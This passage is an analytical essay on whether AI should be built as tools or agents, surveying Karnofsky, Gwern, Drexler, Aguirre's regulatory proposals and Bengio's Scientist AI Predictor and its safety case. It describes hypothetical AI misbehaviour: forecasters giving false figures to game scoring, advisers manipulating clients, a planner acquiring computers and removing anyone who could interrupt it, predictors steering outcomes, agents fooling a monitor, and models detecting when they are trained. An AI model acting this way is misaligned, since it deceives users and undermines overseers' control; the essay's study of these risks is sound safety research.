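Another approach, suggested by Karnofsky's pseudocode, is to predict what would follow from each possible action instead of what will actually happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses forecasts of this kind. In its simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because the infections happen only if the forecast is 50% or lower.

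A forecast that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it can be right whichever policy the government chooses. Boeken and colleagues show that this method requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the choice it is conditional on. A forecast conditional only on a patient's choice of drug fails this requirement if it frightens him into killing himself.

Even when the condition holds, scoring forecasts for accuracy can reward a false one. Suppose a clinic always uses whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate. The first works for 50% of patients and the second for 25%. If the system reports both figures truthfully, the clinic chooses the first, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the system falsely gives the first a success rate of 20%, the clinic chooses the second, half as many patients recover, and the expected squared error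 falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the false forecast because the clinic never tries the first treatment.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of problem in general, but they offer two remedies. One uses the fact that expected squared error has two parts:

p × (1 − p) + (p − f)²,

where p is the true success rate and f is the forecast. The first part comes from chance, and the system can lower it by steering the clinic towards a more predictable treatment. The second comes from the forecast being wrong. If the clinic estimates the second part from the results of several patients and scores only that, the false forecast no longer brings any advantage. It also brings no penalty unless the clinic sometimes uses the first treatment anyway, which means giving some patients a treatment that the forecast says is worse.

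The other remedy is to score the system mainly on how well things turn out for the user, with a small bonus for giving the right probability for the recommended treatment. The false forecast then scores lower on average, because recovery is less likely with the second treatment. But the clinic must first decide what counts as a good result, including how to score a patient who recovers but goes deaf. According to Claim B, nobody needs to do this for a system without goals, yet the clinic has to do it just to get a truthful comparison of two treatments.

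## Do useful tools stay tools?

The clinic could also stop asking for advice and let the system prescribe the treatments. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that most users will eventually do something like this, because they want the result. For example, a driver asks for the quickest route to the airport because they want to get there.

Gwern thinks agents will replace tools partly because people slow tools down and partly because acting makes a system better at answering questions. Bostrom and Armstrong add that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend an agent. These claims need separate tests, because evidence for one may not support the others.

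### The person who approves each step

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company takes nine minutes to draft a reply to a customer, and a manager takes one minute to approve it. The company then buys a program that drafts 100 times as fast. A reply now takes 1.09 minutes instead of ten, which is only 9.2 times as fast, and no improvement in drafting can ever make it more than ten times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

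speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Here h is the share of the original time that the person's step takes, and s is how much faster everything else becomes.

When the clerk wrote the drafts, dropping the manager's approval would have saved 10% of the time. With the program writing them, dropping the approval makes the process 12 times as fast. The better the tool, the more the company gains by turning it into an agent. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never become more than twice as fast while that person stays involved.

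But approval also catches mistakes. If the manager's minute costs 50p and a mistaken letter costs £100, checking pays for itself as long as it catches a mistake in more than one letter in 200. A good enough program will make fewer mistakes than that, so checking its letters will no longer be worth the money. For a decision that could cost £1 million, the same minute is worth spending even if it prevents only one mistake in a million. The economic argument is strong for frequent decisions where mistakes are cheap, and much weaker for rare ones where they are expensive. It also depends on who pays for the mistakes, since a company has less reason to keep a check that mainly protects other people.

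Sometimes the person's check does more harm than good. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

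Some recent evidence shows how much people slow down more complicated work. METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published its report in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control, and much of the gain came from using models as research assistants. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, and it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

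Keeping people in charge has therefore not prevented a large speed-up so far. But an assistant that writes and runs its own code already acts as an agent within its assignment. The findings show that people can still direct such work, but they don't show that people approve every step.

### Choosing what to compute

Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to look at, how long to think and which data to collect. This argument from intelligence would apply even without time pressure.

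Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to work, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she tests doses at random, she needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the threshold to within 0.001. If she instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, every result halves the range, and ten tests are enough. The number of tests needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε for random testing and like log(1/ε) for well-chosen tests. Choosing data rarely helps this much in real problems, but it often helps.

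Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain. Good players also avoid terrible moves, so a program trained only on their games may not respond well to one.

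He backs this up with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. This is true of scores, because the highest score among all of an agent's options can't be lower than the highest score among some of them. But the score may not measure what people want. A forecaster that can also move money, for example, could score well by predicting a bank run and then causing it.

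Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, a mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Modern language models all use attention, so by this standard they are all already somewhat like agents. But giving some words in a question more weight than others changes nothing outside the computer.

A system can also decide to think for longer and still only report its answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. It put the model's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about that long. Leading models that can reason at length and use tools reach many hours on other tests. The tests differ, so we can't calculate exactly how much the extra thinking contributes, but it seems to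 help a great deal.

Looking things up and running experiments are harder cases. Karnofsky answered that the tool can report what data would help and leave people to collect it, which again takes a minute of the manager's time. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) suggests that ordinary program code could search databases and run other tools under explicit rules, while the predictor stays non-agentic. Any learned component that picks the searches should aim at better predictions, not at effects in the world. But if developers train the predictor on feedback from what happens after its own outputs, they again select it for the consequences of those outputs.

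Gwern is probably right that choosing helps, but a system can make many of the most useful choices without affecting the world much. The argument is strongest for problems that nobody can solve from existing records, such as controlling a robot's arm, where the system has to try something and see what happens.

### Plans that use agents

In passages from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom worries that a powerful program could become dangerous while searching for an answer. The program might plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing resources, and find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. If it carries out its search plans automatically, it could do this before it reports anything. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could more easily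 see the criteria behind its output.

This can happen only if the search has some way to act. Karnofsky's program goes through a fixed list and scores each entry, so if "buy more computers" were on the list, the program would only score it. With a search program that can rent servers or send messages, the danger comes from letting it carry out steps that no person has seen.

Armstrong makes a simpler argument in *Tools want to become agents*. The best plan for achieving a goal makes good use of all the user's resources, and the AI is one of the most useful. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

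A charity might ask for the best way to raise £1 million by Christmas. The tool compares hiring three fundraisers, posting letters to old donors, and connecting itself to the charity's email account to write to 200,000 people and adjust its appeals as they reply. If its predictions are good, it may well rank the last option highest. It doesn't need to want anything to do this; it only needs to score the options accurately. Armstrong also suggests that the tool might hide this part of the plan, but Karnofsky's pseudocode gives it no reason to.

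One reader objected that people can tell the tool to do a limited task and stop, and that it then wouldn't create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that stopping the present calculation doesn't limit what happens afterwards. A program told to suggest a plan and stop can follow that instruction and still suggest that people connect it to the email account.

The charity's staff can still reject the plan. This is easy if the plan is clear about what it involves and harder if it consists of 400 lines of installation instructions. But they may not want to reject it, and people rarely need an AI to suggest such a plan. Companies connected language models to email and web browsers on their own initiative.

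### From predictor to agent in a few lines of code

The program that makes this connection can be very short. A shop might use a scaffold to handle complaints about missing parcels:

1. It sends the model a task ("find the parcel and keep the customer informed"), a list of available commands, and notes on everything done so far. It then asks for the next step.
2. The model's answer might be a command to look up the order number.
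3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the notes.
4. It goes back to step 1, until the model's answer is "finished" or 50 rounds have passed.

If the order number is wrong, the notes will then contain the error message, and the model will probably suggest searching by email address instead.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes such loops in the terms that researchers use for sequential decisions. At each step t the world is in some state s_t, which the system sees only partly. The system chooses an action a_t using what it observes and its memory m_t. The action may be a piece of text, a message or a command to another program, and commands change the world:

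s_{t+1} is drawn from T(· | s_t, a_t),

where T gives the probability of each next state. A mistake in a command can therefore spread into the shop's records and affect later decisions.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) treats this kind of autonomy as a matter of degree. At one end, the system proposes each action for a person to approve. At the other, it runs continuously and a person can only override it. The shop can move most of the way along this scale by changing step 3 so that the scaffold no longer waits for a click.

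At first, the goal is in the task written at step 1, where the shop can read and change it. But some of it can move into the notes. If the model writes "get access to the courier's database" in round 6, that aim is part of the input in round 7 and every later round, though nobody at the shop chose it. A person can still find it in the notes and delete it.

A goal that training has put in the model is much harder to remove. Developers now reward models for finishing long tasks inside loops like this one, and Soares expects such training to produce systems that keep pursuing something. If he is right, editing the task may no longer change everything the system pursues.

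### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the most developed reply to the claim that advanced AI must take the form of general agents. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a book or designing an aircraft. In his view, many systems with limited tasks can together provide every such service, including developing new services. He calls this "comprehensive AI services".

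Drexler's clearest example is translation. A translation system works better with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Making the system better and more efficient leaves less reason to spend computation on anything else. Drexler makes the same argument about engineering design. One component turns a conversation into a specification, another generates possible designs, and others simulate and score them. None of these components has to rank states of the world, and the client remains involved because the design has to be what the client wants.

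He answers Gwern's bottleneck argument by distinguishing between the roles people can play in a process. Someone who approves every step slows it down, but someone who sets the objectives or watches for danger can work outside the loop. He accepts that competition favours handing over decisions in missile defence or financial trading, where milliseconds matter. But he argues that long-term strategy leaves more time, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options.

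Drexler also explains how to keep an adviser from manipulating its clients. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to a client who would accept it 40% of the time, and another is worth 6 and would be accepted 90% of the time. If developers reward the adviser for results, its average reward is 4 for the first plan and 5.4 for the second, so it learns to offer the worse one. It also gets more reward by making any plan sound more appealing. If developers instead score each plan by what would happen if the client accepted it, the first plan scores 10 and the second scores 6, and persuasion doesn't raise either score. This method still has the problem of the clinic that never discovers a false forecast, because nobody sees the results of the plans that clients reject.

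Drexler expects people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, partly because good AI services would make them easier to build. He includes agents with stable, bounded tasks among his services, and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. He also warns that services might behave like an agent when combined, and that competition often rewards advice that manipulates people.

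A single language model can now translate, write code and discuss contracts, so Drexler's expectation that broad ability would come mainly from combining specialised systems looks dated. Combining systems also creates problems. According to research cited in *A Capability Framework*, most failures of multi-agent systems come from how people specify the work and coordinate the parts, not from the reasoning of any one agent. None of this refutes Drexler's main point that wide knowledge doesn't require an open-ended goal, since a company can still use a general model for a limited task.

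### How the predictions of 2012 turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky replied that it was not obvious developers would or should build it that way. In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* invited readers to judge the two sides. One reader gave Karnofsky credit for anticipating general text generators so early, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

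That verdict still seems fair. The language models of 2023 could answer questions on almost any subject but did very little unless asked, so such general ability does not require a system that acts on its own.

Yudkowsky's side also overestimated how hard it would be to get an AI to work out what a user wants. In 2017 Soares used the example of filling a cauldron with water to show how hard it is to give an AI a goal. An AI that maximises the probability of a full cauldron might flood the room to be more certain that it is full. Another commenter pointed out in 2023 that a language model controlling a robot would probably just fill the cauldron, using common sense. Working out what a user wants was the first of Yudkowsky's four "magical" components, and training on human text provided much of this ability. The commenter added that this doesn't remove worries about deception or power-seeking.

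Developers then trained and sold their models as agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) catalogued deployed systems that can work out how to reach a goal, affect the world with little human involvement, and act as if they were pursuing an objective. Developers disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of these systems and reported safety evaluations by outsiders for fewer than 10%.

The ability of such systems has grown quickly, as measured by METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

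In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

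There are reasons not to take the exact numbers too literally:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that progress from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
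- Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real, messy work.

Even perfect measurements would not fully settle the 2012 dispute. A long horizon shows that a model can do well when somebody gives it a task and runs it in a loop. It doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own, or that the model would be less useful if a person carried out the steps. Strong commercial demand for agents supports Gwern's economic argument. It is much weaker evidence about whether tools are possible, because hardly any leading developer has tried to see how much a pure tool could do.

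The record is more directly relevant to his argument from intelligence. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers automatically. Rewarding models for succeeding at a task, and not only for predicting text, has clearly made them better at it. But a model rewarded for correct proofs needn't act on anything outside the test, and people can later use it just to answer questions.

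### Keeping AI as tools by law

If the market favours agents, people who prefer tools may have to rely on policy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the best-known proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with one of these properties, more carefully regulate those with two, and ban those with all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

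He proposes four measures:

1. Developers would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments would cap that computation, enforcing the limits partly through security features in the chips. Few companies make such chips, which should make the caps easier to enforce.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even without negligence, while more limited systems would get legal protection from this liability.
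4. Regulation would become stricter as systems become more dangerous, with the most capable needing strong guarantees of safety before anyone builds them.

Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more broadly than usual. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, counts a bot that bids in auctions among the least worrying systems, because it is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Such a bot chooses and carries out its own actions, so Karnofsky would call it an agent. Aguirre instead requires meaningful human control. People should make the important decisions, and any autonomous part should come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs about programs will eventually provide some of these guarantees.

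He admits that this would delay cures for some diseases. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little overall, and that waiting is better because they could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people could manage powerful tools, which can still help criminals and put people out of work.

An obvious objection is that tools and agents are hard to distinguish in law. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It also warns that rules aimed only at the most autonomous systems can miss a system that plans and carries out several steps with a single model, even though that system already has the loop and the access to other programs that create the risk. The difference can be small, as the shop's scaffold shows. A developer could sell a model that only answers questions,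 and a customer could add the loop in an afternoon.

Caps on computation partly avoid this problem, because inspectors can count chips without defining an agent. But the caps limit how capable a system is, not whether it acts, so they would allow an agent that stays under the limit and ban a pure question answerer that exceeds it. Liability addresses action more directly, provided the law settles whether the developer or the customer is responsible for the loop. Competition is another problem, because a country that bans general agents may fear that its rivals won't. Aguirre replies that a race for AGI would give power to the machines rather than their builders, but this will restrain governments only if they believe it.

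## Can a predictor without goals be built on purpose?

Limits on agents would have fewer drawbacks if developers could build a system that is just as knowledgeable but has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks they can. He and colleagues proposed such a design, Scientist AI, in February 2025, and that June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In July 2026 he and 15 co-authors published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a mathematical account of the design's central component, the Predictor.

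In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares a predictor without goals to the laws of physics. A very good simulation of those laws would predict what happens to people without preferring any outcome. He traces the unwanted goals of current models to two sources: the models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for the effects of their answers. The Predictor's data are meant to address the first source, and its training rule is meant to address the second.

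### From a forum post to an answer

Suppose Tom writes on his village's forum, "The old bridge will carry a van." The first stage, contextualisation, turns his post into the record "Tom wrote on the village forum on 3 March 2024 that the old bridge will carry a van," which is true whether or not he is right about the bridge.

Contextualisation records most text as a "communication act" with its source and date. It uses plain factual statements only for direct measurements, the results of computations, and proofs. For example, an inspector's reading becomes "The old bridge sagged 4 cm under a one-tonne load on 12 May 2023." A post that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", becomes the fact that somebody said hello.

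The second stage estimates probabilities. When a record reports a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Tom may have written his post because the bridge is strong, or because he wants vans to stop using his own road. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that the data and the prior assumptions together support. For a claim that is either true or false,

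odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

In this example, the odds that the bridge is strong start even. If Tom had a 30% chance of writing his post if the bridge was strong and a 20% chance if it was weak, the post raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If the inspector's reading is four times as likely for a weak bridge as for a strong one, it then lowers the odds to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

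If 20 neighbours copied Tom's post, a language model trained on the forum would give the sentence a higher probability. The Predictor's estimate should hardly change, because the copies add almost no new evidence about the bridge.

The Predictor can produce its estimate in one quick pass through a neural network. It can also work more slowly with a component called the Explainer, which generates relevant statements, such as "The beams have rusted." If that statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a van has a 6% chance of getting across if the beams have rusted and a 48% chance if they haven't, the van's overall chance is the average, 27%. People can read the statements and check the probability of each.

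In the third stage, a scaffold decides whether to give the answer to the driver who asked. Its guardrail uses the Predictor again, this time to estimate the chance of an event H that the designers have defined as harmful, such as somebody getting badly hurt on the bridge. The scaffold withholds an answer q if

logit P(H | release q) − logit P(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. An answer of 27% will probably keep the driver off the bridge. If it lowers the chance of H from 0.2% to 0.1%, the scaffold releases it. An answer of 90% might tempt him to cross and raise the chance of H to 0.6%. That is an increase of 1.1, so with α at 0.5 he would get only the word "noprediction".

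LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a starker example, in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

Much of this is still a specification. Bengio's team lists what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The design also rules out the shortcut of starting from an existing language model, although the team suggests doing so in experiments. They argue that the converted text loses no information, because asking the Predictor what somebody wrote next would recover a language model's predictions. If so, the Predictor could in principle become as capable as a language model, but they haven't tested this.

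### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, since the guardrail depends on such forecasts. But training might also reward it for causing the effects it forecasts. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who is asked to predict the World Cup while playing for Brazil. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Engineers may not reward, rank or select any version of the Predictor based on the effects of its answers, whether those effects have happened or are only predicted by it. They train it on a fixed set of records, and its loss is lowest when its answers match the Bayesian posterior.

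The rule applies to the developers' decisions as well as to the training algorithm, because Krueger and colleagues found that choosing among trained models can also select for steering. A company therefore couldn't keep whichever Predictor forecast best in a trial with customers. It could only add the trial's outcomes to the records used to train a later Predictor.

Companies routinely notice that a released model misleads people and retrain it until the complaints stop. Taken strictly, the rule also forbids this, so developers would have to make such corrections in the scaffold instead.

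*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a formal version of the rule, based on symmetry. For example, a marker might start at 0 on a number line and move one step left or right each second. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker to +5 and still be accurate, by announcing 75% whenever the marker is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above.

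Nothing in the past distinguishes left from right here, so swapping them throughout the future should leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. This requires

Q(right, at position z) = 1 − Q(right, at position −z),

where Q is the announced probability. The steering Predictor fails, because it announces 75% at both +3 and −3, and the two should add up to 100%. But a Predictor that steers the marker back to 0 passes, since it announces 25% at +3 and 75% at −3. Bengio's team acknowledges this gap.

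The formal rule requires the training process to treat such mirror images alike. A trained Predictor can still break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, and the team says testing the requirement from outside would be difficult. The protection also depends on how many symmetries the world has. A bank's survival and its failure are not mirror images, so the rule may offer little protection against a Predictor that steers towards one of them.

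### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Real training does not reach the exact posterior, and an imperfect Predictor it produces might be dangerous. The team calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the logit of H by more than a fixed allowance, compared with releasing no answers. For example, an allowance of 0.1 lets the odds of H rise by up to about 11%.

To estimate the risk, they sort all possible Predictors by their training loss and divide them into narrow bands. Their main result is that, at any point in training,

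probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks have random settings, before any training. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose dangerous Predictors make up one in a million of the untrained networks in one band, two in a million in another, and fewer in every other band. R_shell is then two in a million. If training never multiplies the fraction in any band by more than 50, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 50 × 0.000002, or one in 10,000. If training could multiply it by a million, the bound would be 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

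The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. The only hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Nobody has measured either of them, and the team says neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to measure because it includes bands of very accurate networks, which random settings almost never produce. The team suggests searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

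They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails to prevent severe harm to many initially healthy users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If each wrong approval occurs in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, then a fraction 10^−20,000 of Predictors make all 10,000 errors.

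This number is so tiny because the errors are treated as independent, which the team says the theorem doesn't assume. One common cause could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 treated every reply in a warm tone as safe, the fraction would be 1 in 1,000. The experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training had broad effects, give some reason to worry about common causes. But those models had learned many characters by imitating text, which contextualisation is supposed to prevent.

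An appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats the Predictors in a band as points on a sphere with d dimensions, roughly one for each question on which they can err. Suppose that m of these dimensions matter for H, and that a Predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of its total squared error falls on them. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the dangerous fraction is at most

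exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), with b = m/d.

With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, the average share is 1%. If harm requires a share of 5%, the fraction is below 1 in 10^89. But this calculation gives almost no protection if networks tend to err on dangerous questions, so that the average share is already near 5%. The team accepts that the argument can fail in this way.

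The algebra of the bound needs only a finite C_bad, but the wider safety case also assumes that:

- the records are true and informative, and nobody has chosen them or the prior to steer the result;
- factual statements keep their ordinary meaning, even when they concern things nobody has observed;
- training follows the consequence-invariant rule and includes enough questions about harm;
- dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, and training doesn't make them much more common;
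- a guardrail that used the exact posterior would itself be safe.

The last assumption is open to doubt because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. If 1,000 answers each raised the logit of H by 0.01, every one would pass a threshold of 0.5. If their effects added up, the total increase would be 10, which would multiply the odds of H by about 22,000.

A simpler result doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior exactly. This result still needs the last assumption, and it doesn't cover Predictors used before training brings them close to the posterior.

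### Hidden searches and unspoken information

Training for accuracy might produce a network that runs its own search for ways to achieve some goal, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. Bengio's team replies that the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, such a network would have to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, which would make it one of the dangerous Predictors that the bound already covers.

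After this reply, the disagreement is about C_bad. The Predictor's questions vary enormously, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that such variety favours internal search. If searching networks were also more likely to be dangerous, training could make dangerous networks much more common than they were at the start. The consequence-invariant rule doesn't reward results, which removes the most obvious reason for a search to aim at anything outside the network, but it is unknown whether that keeps C_bad small.

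A network may also contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Explainer helps because it states the reasons for an estimate in ordinary sentences, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false reassurance would therefore need a chain of supporting statements that all looked consistent. The team claims only a partial solution, because information that the network can't put into words could remain hidden.

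Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a complete Predictor. With enough data and computation, he says, people can trust the Predictor when it is highly confident, even though it may answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out. The scaffold can then avoid acting on anything uncertain. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the scaffold would query the Predictor about whether the probability of harm lies between, say, 1% and 2%, which the data and the prior determine.

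The formal version of this guarantee follows almost directly from assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The guarantee also allows the Predictor to be confidently wrong on rare questions, which may include the most important ones.

Asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned the meaning of statements about things nobody observes. For example, the Predictor might start treating "the patient suffered harm" as if it meant "somebody reported harm". The two statements would agree in nearly every record but differ when a harmed patient kept quiet. Bengio has arguments against this kind of shift in meaning but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests developing tests for it.

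### Forecasts that take their own effects into account

The Predictor in the 2026 design has to consider how announcing a forecast affects the outcome, because it must answer questions of the form "What will happen if the scaffold announces q?" Training doesn't reward it for the answer's effects. One critic of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor which ignores its own influence must predict worse, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. That would be a serious weakness, but the 2026 Predictor doesn't ignore its influence.

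The design treats an announcement as an intervention, which can change the future but is no evidence about the past. If the scaffold announces that the bridge will probably collapse, the Predictor should predict fewer vans on it tomorrow, but shouldn't treat the announcement as evidence that the beams were already weak yesterday.

The scaffold then looks for an announcement that remains accurate once people have heard it:

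q = Q(y | the scaffold announces q).

In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once announced. The scaffold must choose among such forecasts by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest chance of harm. Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once announced, as with the infection forecast that triggers social distancing. The scaffold can then announce the forecast that would be closest to accurate.

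Part of the criticism still holds, because the first Predictor would have to learn about its influence from records made before anyone used it. The team suggests creating small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. But those results may poorly predict how a stock market reacts to a forecaster that everyone trusts.

A system can learn what causes what without acting if its records include experiments that other people have run. Another critic overlooked this in arguing that a system must act to learn causes, since records of things that happen together don't show which caused the other. But if nobody has run the necessary experiment, people or the scaffold must run it, while a competing agent might run it itself. The Predictor could then lose customers to the agent even if it is safer.

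### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers one danger, that the Predictor develops hidden goals. People could still misuse honest answers, and the argument doesn't cover deliberately deceptive questions or interactions between several Predictors.

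It also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The team judges danger by the posterior rather than by outcomes. If there is no evidence that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior probability of harm may be low, and the guardrail may allow instructions for making it. People could then die even though the Predictor met the team's safety standard.

The argument that the Predictor is safe also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of it. Anyone could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do and use a scaffold to carry out the answer. Bengio says that this agency would at least be under human control, and that people who don't want it can avoid asking such questions. But the property that makes the Predictor safe doesn't prevent other people from asking them.

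LawZero wants to use the Predictor to monitor other companies' agents. A critic of the 2025 version pointed out that an agent more capable than the Predictor might be able to fool it. The Predictor's honesty wouldn't help much, because its best estimate of what the agent was doing could still be wrong.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. So far there is little experimental evidence that this works. The experiment described in LawZero's *Research* tested ordinary language models, not the Predictor. The researchers added noise to the models' internal activity, or masked parts of it, while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could easily identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use such masking in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being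 trained, which is relevant to the danger LawZero wants to avoid.

The team proposes several tests of its assumptions. One would compare a Predictor's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody made that claim. Another would fine-tune a language model on contextualised data to see whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately.

LawZero now has more support for such work. In July, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to help it train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding.

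### Where the values go

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in LawZero's announcement of that funding (2026) that Scientist AI works "purely on the basis of facts". The Predictor's target does leave out anyone's wishes about the future, but people still have to make several choices that the facts don't settle.

| Part of the design | What somebody has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
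| Prior | Which explanations start out more probable | Whether the odds on the bridge start even |
| Records | What to collect, and what counts as a fact | Whether anyone measures the bridge |
| Harmful event H | What the guardrail should prevent | Whether a wrecked van counts, or only an injury |
| Thresholds | How much extra risk is acceptable | Whether α is 0.5 or 0.05 |
| Choice among self-fulfilling forecasts | Which accurate forecast to announce | Whether to announce a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run |

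The team wants a neutral prior that favours explanations with short descriptions. Typically, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable at the start. But an explanation's length depends on the language used to write it. Plenty of evidence can outweigh a poor choice of language, but rare dangers often have the least evidence.

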